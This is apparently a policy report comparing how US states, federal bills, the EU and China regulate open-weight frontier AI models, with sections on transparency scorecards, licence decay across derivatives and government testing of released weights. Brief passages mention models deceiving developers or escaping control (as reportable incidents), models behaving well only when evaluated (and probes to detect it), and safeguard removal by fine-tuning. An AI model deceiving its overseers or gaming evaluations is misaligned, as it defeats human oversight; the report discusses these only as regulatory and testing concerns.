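None of the definitions mentions weights, but publishing weights fits them easily. Customers of a closed service can usually only use a model and combine it with other software, but people who download a model can also copy and modify it. The framework duty supports this reading. It requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, so the drafters evidently expected some developers to release theirs.

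Under the California and New York laws, making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore give the weights to a testing firm before launch without having to issue a transparency report. The Illinois exception also covers "researching" a model. A developer that shared weights with a few approved laboratories under a research licence could probably use that wider exception. A developer that posted the weights publicly on Hugging Face would find it hard to argue that research was the primary purpose, whatever the licence said.

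A large frontier developer must provide the same documents whether or not it publishes a model's weights, whereas the EU gives open-weight developers an exemption. The uniform rule is simpler, and it is better for checking safety claims because outsiders cannot tell from published weights how the developer tested the model.

### Open-weight developers outside the laws

The revenue test is likely to favour open-weight developers. A company that sells access to a closed model earns money when people use it, while a company that gives away weights may earn little from an equally capable model. Training at 10^26 operations is expensive, but a start-up can pay for it with investors' money, which is not revenue.

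Suppose such a start-up has $400 million in revenue and publishes the weights of a frontier model. It must publish the basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a framework, assess risks or summarise its assessments. A competitor with $600 million in revenue and a closed model of the same ability must do all of that. The civil penalties for breaking these duties also apply only to large developers, so there is little to enforce the start-up's remaining duties. A small laboratory owned by a big company can still count as a large developer, because the revenue test includes affiliates. The test would normally exclude nonprofit institutes such as Ai2, even if their models reached the computing threshold. New York separately exempts academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities.

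California's legislators acknowledged in the preamble to SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider input from the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. Outsiders can't easily do this now because developers often don't disclose their training compute.

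The texts do not exempt foreign developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's law has no geographical limit and that its drafters meant it to apply beyond the state's borders. The chart describes New York's RAISE Act as limited to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, but the act as amended also covers models "deployed" there. Under the definition above, a company in Beijing that lets New Yorkers download its weights arguably deploys the model in New York.

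Enforcing this would be difficult. The EU requires many foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the Union, but these states do not. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners, their offices in the state and a contact person, and fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. If a Chinese developer with no American offices or assets ignored the requirement, the state would have to establish jurisdiction over it and then find assets to collect from. Companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai might avoid the laws by falling below the computing threshold or the revenue threshold, or because the states cannot reach them in China. Alibaba is too large to fall below the revenue threshold, so it would have to rely on the computing threshold or its location.

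### Incidents and penalties

The laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": interference with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

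California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Illinois also gives them 72 hours, starting when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office of the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but each state will publish anonymised totals every year.

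These deadlines work only if the developer learns of the incident. The operator of a closed model can check its logs for misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs from other people's machines. It may learn of an attack from the news, or never learn that its model was involved. The first kind of incident covers only "unauthorized" modification, and an open licence authorises modification. Somebody who removes the safeguards from a freely licensed model has therefore not caused an incident of that kind, although any resulting catastrophe could still count as the second kind.

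Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. These are capped at $1 million per violation in California, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. The EU's AI Office can also order a model withdrawn, a power that none of the three American laws gives a regulator.

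### Who checks the documents

Critics object to SB 53 because nobody systematically verifies what developers publish under it. The title of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, reflects this objection.

The text of SB 53 supports the critics. A large developer must describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any, and the developer could truthfully state in its transparency report that none took part. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries about internal use, but it has no express power to inspect a company's test records or run its own tests. The remaining checks are the threat of a lawsuit over a false statement and employees who come forward. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the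 authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Employee reports can expose a lie that someone inside the company knows about, but they are less useful for catching an honest mistake or a test that was too easy.

New York's law does not require audits either, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it lacks California's whistleblower protections. However, the state's regulator can write rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

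Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move "from transparency to verification". A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

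The Illinois law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

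This largely answers the objection, and it matters particularly for open-weight developers, whose test records stay hidden even when their weights are public. An auditor checking whether the developer followed its framework would need those records. For example, if the developer reports in its model card that it tested a version with refusals removed, the auditor could ask for the logs.

The auditor must assess only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the state's right to see the report is subject to the developer's redactions. The law does not expressly give the auditor access to the model itself, so access will largely depend on what counts as reasonably necessary "materials".

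A penalty of up to $3 million for repeatedly skipping the audit may not deter the largest companies, although they would find it awkward to explain to customers and investors. Under the law, Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits.

### The federal review and the voluntary accord

US federal measures for AI developers have so far been mostly voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order days before 4 June 2026 establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. In early August, the White House invited companies to review its new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

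The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models from American developers. This arguably gets the priorities backwards, because officials can do least about open-weight models after release. The exclusion could be defended on the grounds that delay would give Chinese open-weight developers an advantage, or that officials can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation. Such testing can inform officials, but it doesn't expand what they can still prevent.

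The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a Senate proposal to require approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, officials and company leaders set deadlines for its main goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord nonbinding. If the companies meet the auditor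 deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. The accord covers some open-weight developers, since Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights, but it does not cover companies that have not signed.

Two weeks before Duball's report, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media told the Senate in a letter that such voluntary promises were not enough, because companies decide how far they go (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. FAR.AI, which had tested Inkling by invitation before its release, also signed the letter.

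### Bills in Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over whether federal law should replace the state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reported that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the draft's requirements for frontier models the most important part for many developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill dated 22 July under Obernolte's name, addressed federal oversight of frontier models separately.

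By December the direction had changed. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals: Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

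The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

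The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing the center to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

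The most significant provision for open-weight developers is testing before release, which would give the government a chance to act before the weights are public. The liability rule could be just as important. If someone else fine-tunes a published model and the derivative causes unintended damage, a court would have to decide whether it was still the original developer's model. A developer liable for every derivative might keep its weights closed, while one liable for none would have less reason to test how its model behaves after tampering.

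The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations for testing, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. An emergency order could keep an open-weight model from spreading only if the developer received the order before uploading the weights.

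### China: rules for services, guidance for developers

China's main binding rules apply to public services more than to models. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that does this through an API also counts as a provider. The Measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering such services to the public.

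A provider must use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property. When it finds illegal content, it must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. Since September 2025, separate rules have required services to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata.

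The Measures do not mention publishing weights. A developer that only uploads files has a good argument that it is not providing a service, and that whoever builds a public chatbot on the weights is responsible for meeting the requirements. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also run public services, so the rules apply to them because of those services, not because they release weights. The documents go to the authorities, and unlike the three American states, China does not use these rules to make developers publish risk assessments.

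*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, shows what officials looked for in a security assessment. It required providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, and to show that it refused at least 95 per cent of a sample. Many of its risk categories concern political content, discrimination and individual rights, so high refusal rates in a Chinese record may reveal little about how a model handles questions on dangerous biology. The document also required providers that built on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. An open-weight developer that wanted Chinese companies to build public services on its model therefore had a commercial reason to file it, even if the Measures did not oblige it to. A recommended national standard succeeded the document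 in 2025.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, is official guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. The committee first issued it in September 2024, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Since the first version, it has warned that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models others build on it, which is the central problem with open-weight derivatives. The 2024 version advised developers to test their models regularly and write detailed test reports, which applies equally to developers that only publish weights. But developers can follow this advice without showing the reports to anyone. A Chinese company could therefore publish the weights of a very capable model, run no public service, and have fewer binding documentation duties at home than it would for the same model in the EU.

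### Duties by jurisdiction and release type

The state rows below apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rows for large developers apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Jurisdiction | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, no systemic risk | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public training-content summary | Copyright policy and public training-content summary if the release qualifies for the open-source exemption; otherwise the same as closed |
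| EU, systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same as closed |
| California, large developer | Public framework, transparency report with risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Same as closed |
| New York, large developer, from 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | Same as closed |
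| Illinois, large developer | As in New York, plus annual independent audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Same as closed |
| The three states, smaller developer | Basic transparency report and incident reports, without the main civil penalties | Same as closed |
| US federal government | Voluntary review; nonbinding audit commitment for companies that signed | US models reportedly outside the review; same commitment for companies that signed |
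| China, public service | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could influence opinion; content controls, labels and cooperation with inspectors | Same duties for whoever runs the service |
| China, no public service | Generally outside the 2023 Measures; voluntary guidance | Probably the same for a developer that only publishes weights |

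## Scorecards: what developers publish

A scorecard compares what AI developers have published, whether or not the law requires them to publish it. Its makers draw up a list of questions, look for each company's answers and count or grade them. The most detailed scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. ("Foundation model" means a general-purpose AI model.) The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions, each worth one point. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

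### How the team scored the companies

The questions, which the team calls indicators, fall into three domains. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and human labour. In one of these, the team asks for the five largest sources of licensed training data. Thirty indicators concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 are "downstream" indicators, which concern how people use the model and how the company polices misuse.

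In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. The team itself wrote reports for six others it considered important, using websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent searched the same sources in parallel. For each company, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and it missed material they had found on 4 to 16. The researchers checked everything the agent found.

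The remaining ten companies got no score. Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part, and Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, did not reply. The team also leaves out nonprofit and academic developers, so OLMo and Apertus, two of the few fully open models, do not appear.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores. On average, a company clarified or corrected about 19 disclosures, and its score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Letting companies dispute their scores makes the scores more accurate, because a company knows best where its own documents are, but it favours companies that can spare staff to contest them.

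| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Both | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
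| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Both | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Both | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Consumers | Index team | 14 |
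| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 14 |

### What companies leave out

Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, against 13.8 of 30 for the model and 17.8 of 36 downstream. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from saying what they trained on, and partly to competition. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 upstream points, so these pressures don't always prevent disclosure. IBM may have risked less by disclosing, though, since it put the total cost of its small Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model.

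Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Developers can use good ability results to sell a model, while publishing risk results may expose them to lawsuits. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good test result comes from memorization.

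Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the three best-known open-weight developers in the Index, did not earn the point for publishing risk evaluations at release. Alibaba and DeepSeek, like Mistral, also disclosed no risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer would act, for example by holding a model back. Meta had a safety framework, but Özcan and colleagues note that it did not commit the company to publishing its assessments.

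### The fall from 58 to 41

The two averages measure different things because the team kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. It also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time, with an average score of 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about 5 or 6 points, so roughly two-thirds of the drop in the overall average comes from the change in companies. Among those nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37.

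Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, but a year later neither did. The share of contacted companies willing to write a report also fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stricter questions may have put some companies off taking part, but they cannot explain why OpenAI stopped naming its provider.

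### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

Wan and colleagues report that open-weight developers are more transparent on average, but that openness does not guarantee transparency. The company scores support the second claim much better than the first.

The five open-weight developers average 50.0 points and the eight closed ones 34.9. Without IBM and AI21 Labs, the open-weight average falls to 29.7, below the closed average. A fair comparison also excludes Writer, the closed group's high scorer, which lowers the closed average to 29.6. The full open-weight group has a higher mean than the full closed group but a lower median, at 32 compared with 37.

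Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Of the 1,287 ways to pick five companies out of 13, 199 (about 15 per cent) give a group that scores at least as well as the actual open-weight developers. The gap also depends on how one classifies Mistral, which is known for its open-weight models but whose flagship in 2025 was closed. If Mistral counts as open, the averages become 44.7 and 37.3, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 7.

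Business model explains the scores better than release strategy does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68, and the other nine average about 29. Among those nine, the open-weight developers average 29.7 and the closed ones 28.0. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore asks more questions before buying. But such customers do not always get answers. Amazon, one of the four companies, scored 39.

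Companies that cooperated with the Index team also score higher. Those that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the others 25. Writing a report lets a company reveal facts that outsiders could not find, and on 59 per cent of the upstream indicators only companies that wrote one earned any points. Not writing one probably lowered the scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participation explains less of the gap between open-weight and closed developers, because three of the five open-weight developers and four of the eight closed ones took part. The companies that did not take part may also be more secretive, since they scored lower even on six indicators that outsiders could check from public material, with 3.5 points against 4.6.

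Some evidence favours openness. An open-weight developer had the top score in all three editions, and the open-weight group did better on upstream matters, even though the team changed most of the questions. But release strategy can't account for all the changes in individual companies' scores. Mistral lost 37 points as it switched its flagship from open to closed, while Meta lost 29 points without closing its model.

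Open-weight developers also earned some of their points just by releasing the weights. One indicator is whether the weights are public, and others cover the model's size and architecture, which anyone can read from the files. The next table gives the percentage of available points that each group earned on six subjects.

| Subject | IBM and AI21 Labs | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Eight closed developers |
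|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 88 | 75 | 13 |
| How the company acquired data | 96 | 22 | 18 |
| Computing power and energy | 61 | 26 | 17 |
| Risks | 80 | 13 | 28 |
| Safeguards in the model | 70 | 7 | 40 |
| Monitoring after release | 86 | 10 | 45 |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta described their models much better than the closed developers did, but they described the dangers less well. Open-weight developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models, which partly excuses the low figure for monitoring, but they can still publish their risk tests.

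### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly, and the best-known closed developers score clearly higher than the others. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the fourth edition, dated July 2026, its staff used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Overall scores can range from 0 to 4.3.

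| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
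| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies best known for open weights, average 0.64, compared with 1.90 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four in the first group failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm, and testing by outsiders. The institute recommends that each of them publish a full safety framework.

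The ranking differs from the Transparency Index's partly because it omits IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, and partly because it uses different questions. One question is whether a company prevents people from disabling safeguards by fine-tuning, which it can't do once its weights are public. That is a fair question about safety, but it lowers developers' scores for releasing weights openly, not for poor documentation.

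Country may matter as much as release strategy, since three of the four are Chinese and Chinese rules require reports to the authorities more than to the public. The institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese regulation to help them take this into account. This doesn't explain the score of Mistral, which is French and came last. Among the Chinese companies, the institute found Alibaba slightly more open about its models' tendency to misbehave and Z.ai slightly more transparent overall.

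The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering earns credit directly and gives graders evidence they would not otherwise have, but companies with good practices also have more reason to answer. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which did not.

### Disclosure and accuracy

The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The Transparency Index has the same limit. A company earns the point for risk evaluation if it tested its model and published the results, even if the results were bad or the test was unsound. IBM's report gave its model's scores on a test of harmful answers, such as 0.87 out of 1 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, but much worse scores would have earned the same point. Companies can also earn some points by admitting that they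 don't have the information. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used because it rented the computers can earn the point by naming the cloud provider that does know.

These rules make sense for measuring candour, but they mean that IBM's 95 is not a safety rating. Suppose a developer states that "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology" and publishes a refusal rate of 99 per cent. It can earn the point for disclosure even if its test questions were so crude that any model would have refused them.

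How an outsider can check a developer's published results depends on what else the developer released. IBM was the only company to publish the code and prompts needed to rerun its risk evaluation. Since its weights are also public, anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test and compare the numbers. AI21 Labs published weights and results but not the means to rerun its risk tests, so an outsider has to design new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI published results without weights or the means to rerun the tests, so an outsider has to put new questions to a hosted service.

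Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot check the promises in a safety framework. A company can also change those promises after somebody has graded them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

Some of the Index's makers have argued that disclosure is not enough. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested. The report recommended pairing publication requirements with ways to verify safety claims independently. Three months later, California enacted the publication requirements in SB 53 but did not require audits.

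### Training-content summaries

The training data summary that EU law requires could fill the largest gap in the Transparency Index. The team aligned its 2025 data indicators with the categories in the Commission's template, and it expects scores to rise as companies comply. The companies' flagship models date from May 2025 or earlier and fall under a transition period that ends in August 2027, so the 2025 scores are not evidence of non-compliance.

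No one yet seems to have systematically studied how many developers have published a summary or how good the summaries are. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the Swiss model, provides one example. The model's developers published a summary using the Commission's template and a separate document on transparency and copyright policy. They also identified every dataset and the version they used, and all the datasets are public.

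Apertus's summary is therefore unusually easy to check, because outsiders can compare it with the data. If a developer keeps its data private, the public has only the summary, whether or not the weights are open. The AI Office may have little more information if the developer qualifies for the open-source exemption.

### Use restrictions in derivatives

Many developers also publish rules on how people may use a model, such as a ban on surveillance or malware. For an open-weight model, these rules depend on a licence or use policy that the next user can find.

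Model cards are often no help in finding a developer's usage rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the top 500 open-weight models. About 61 per cent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, and about 18 per cent had custom licences that include use rules. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19 per cent of the sample, and their model cards do not mention Alibaba's usage policy for them.

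The same paper argues that Apache 2.0 does not legally allow such rules, because it grants broad rights that users don't have to accept formally. The weights of *Apertus 1.5* are under Apache 2.0, but people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading them. If the argument is right, the policy may not bind someone who gets a copy from a friend.

Restrictions fade further when people modify a model and upload the result. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced this across Hugging Face in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. In October 2025 they collected records of 2,142,823 public repositories and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds and followed 133,812 derivatives through up to ten successive modifications, such as fine-tuning,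 compression or merging with another model.

A program searched the licence texts for restrictions. In a check against 200 licences that people had helped to label, 96 per cent of the licences it flagged restricted use, and it found 91 per cent of all the licences that restricted use. The share of derivatives that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 35 per cent still show one after two steps and 20 per cent after three. Derivatives of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models followed a broadly similar pattern.

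Xu and colleagues also checked how often public licence information was enough to determine a derivative's status. It was enough for 38 per cent of derivatives one step from their source, about half at some of the next three steps, and 9 per cent at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon". The first-step figure probably matters more in practice, since most derivatives are only a few steps from their source.

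Usually the problem is that someone uploaded a derivative without a recognisable licence. This makes the status of later derivatives uncertain, even if they have their own licences. Merging adds slightly to the problem. When people merged restricted models with unrestricted ones, 6.6 per cent of the resulting models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parents were restricted. The difference may partly reflect the age of the repositories.

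For comparison, the researchers followed strict open-source licences through Python packages. Restrictiveness fell by about half at the first step and then mostly levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a derivative model inherits its parent's abilities through the weights but keeps its parent's rules only if somebody writes them down again. The comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it, because the software measure scores how strict a licence is, while the model measure records whether an ethical restriction is visible.

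The study covers one platform at one moment and leaves out repositories with restricted access. This omission could matter because some developers, including those of Apertus, restrict access to the models that have use policies. A missing notice also does not cancel a legal obligation, so a company that downloads the derivative may still be bound by a rule it has no practical way of discovering.

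Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies. In the first, the platform fills in missing licences by copying the terms of earlier models in the family. This made no difference until it covered more than half of the repositories with missing licences, because many families have no earlier model with stated terms. In the second, every uploader has to declare a licence, and a model with no stated terms anywhere in its ancestry counts as restricted. With 75 per cent coverage, this moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, though individual runs ranged from eight to more than 30.

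## Tests of released weights

Neither the Foundation Model Transparency Index nor the AI Safety Index could check whether companies' published test results were accurate. Outsiders who have a model's weights can check some of those results and also study and modify the model.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

The most direct check is to repeat the developer's own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, did this with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the agency's own cloud servers. To make sure they had set the model up properly, they first reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics,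 and reproduced Z.ai's results.

On three other mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower unless the testers used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. If a developer publishes a score without the prompt and other settings, an outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or ran the test differently.

Repeating a test does not show whether it was a good test. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI tried the model on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's statement may be true of the public benchmarks it covered, but a customer who applied it to programming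 in general would expect too much.

Researchers can also look inside a downloaded model. Each layer computes a long list of numbers as the model processes a question. Researchers can record these numbers and train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. A probe might detect that the model has recognised that a request is dangerous or that it is being tested. Researchers can then alter the numbers and see whether the answer changes. These methods help in testing a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under evaluation, because its answers alone would look fine. They provide weaker evidence that a model lacks particular knowledge, since a probe may find nothing because it was trained to detect the wrong pattern. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the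 frontier.

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that even CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for its evaluations. A university laboratory has the same right as a government to test a large model, but it often lacks the hardware.

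### Government tests of cyberattack ability

Governments have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in this area, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen required only a general technical background, while the hardest eight required at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100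 million tokens each.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| "The Last Ones" | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated price of one full attempt on the network | $46 | $1.19 |
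| Price of the same attempt with Opus 4.5 | $85 | $85 |

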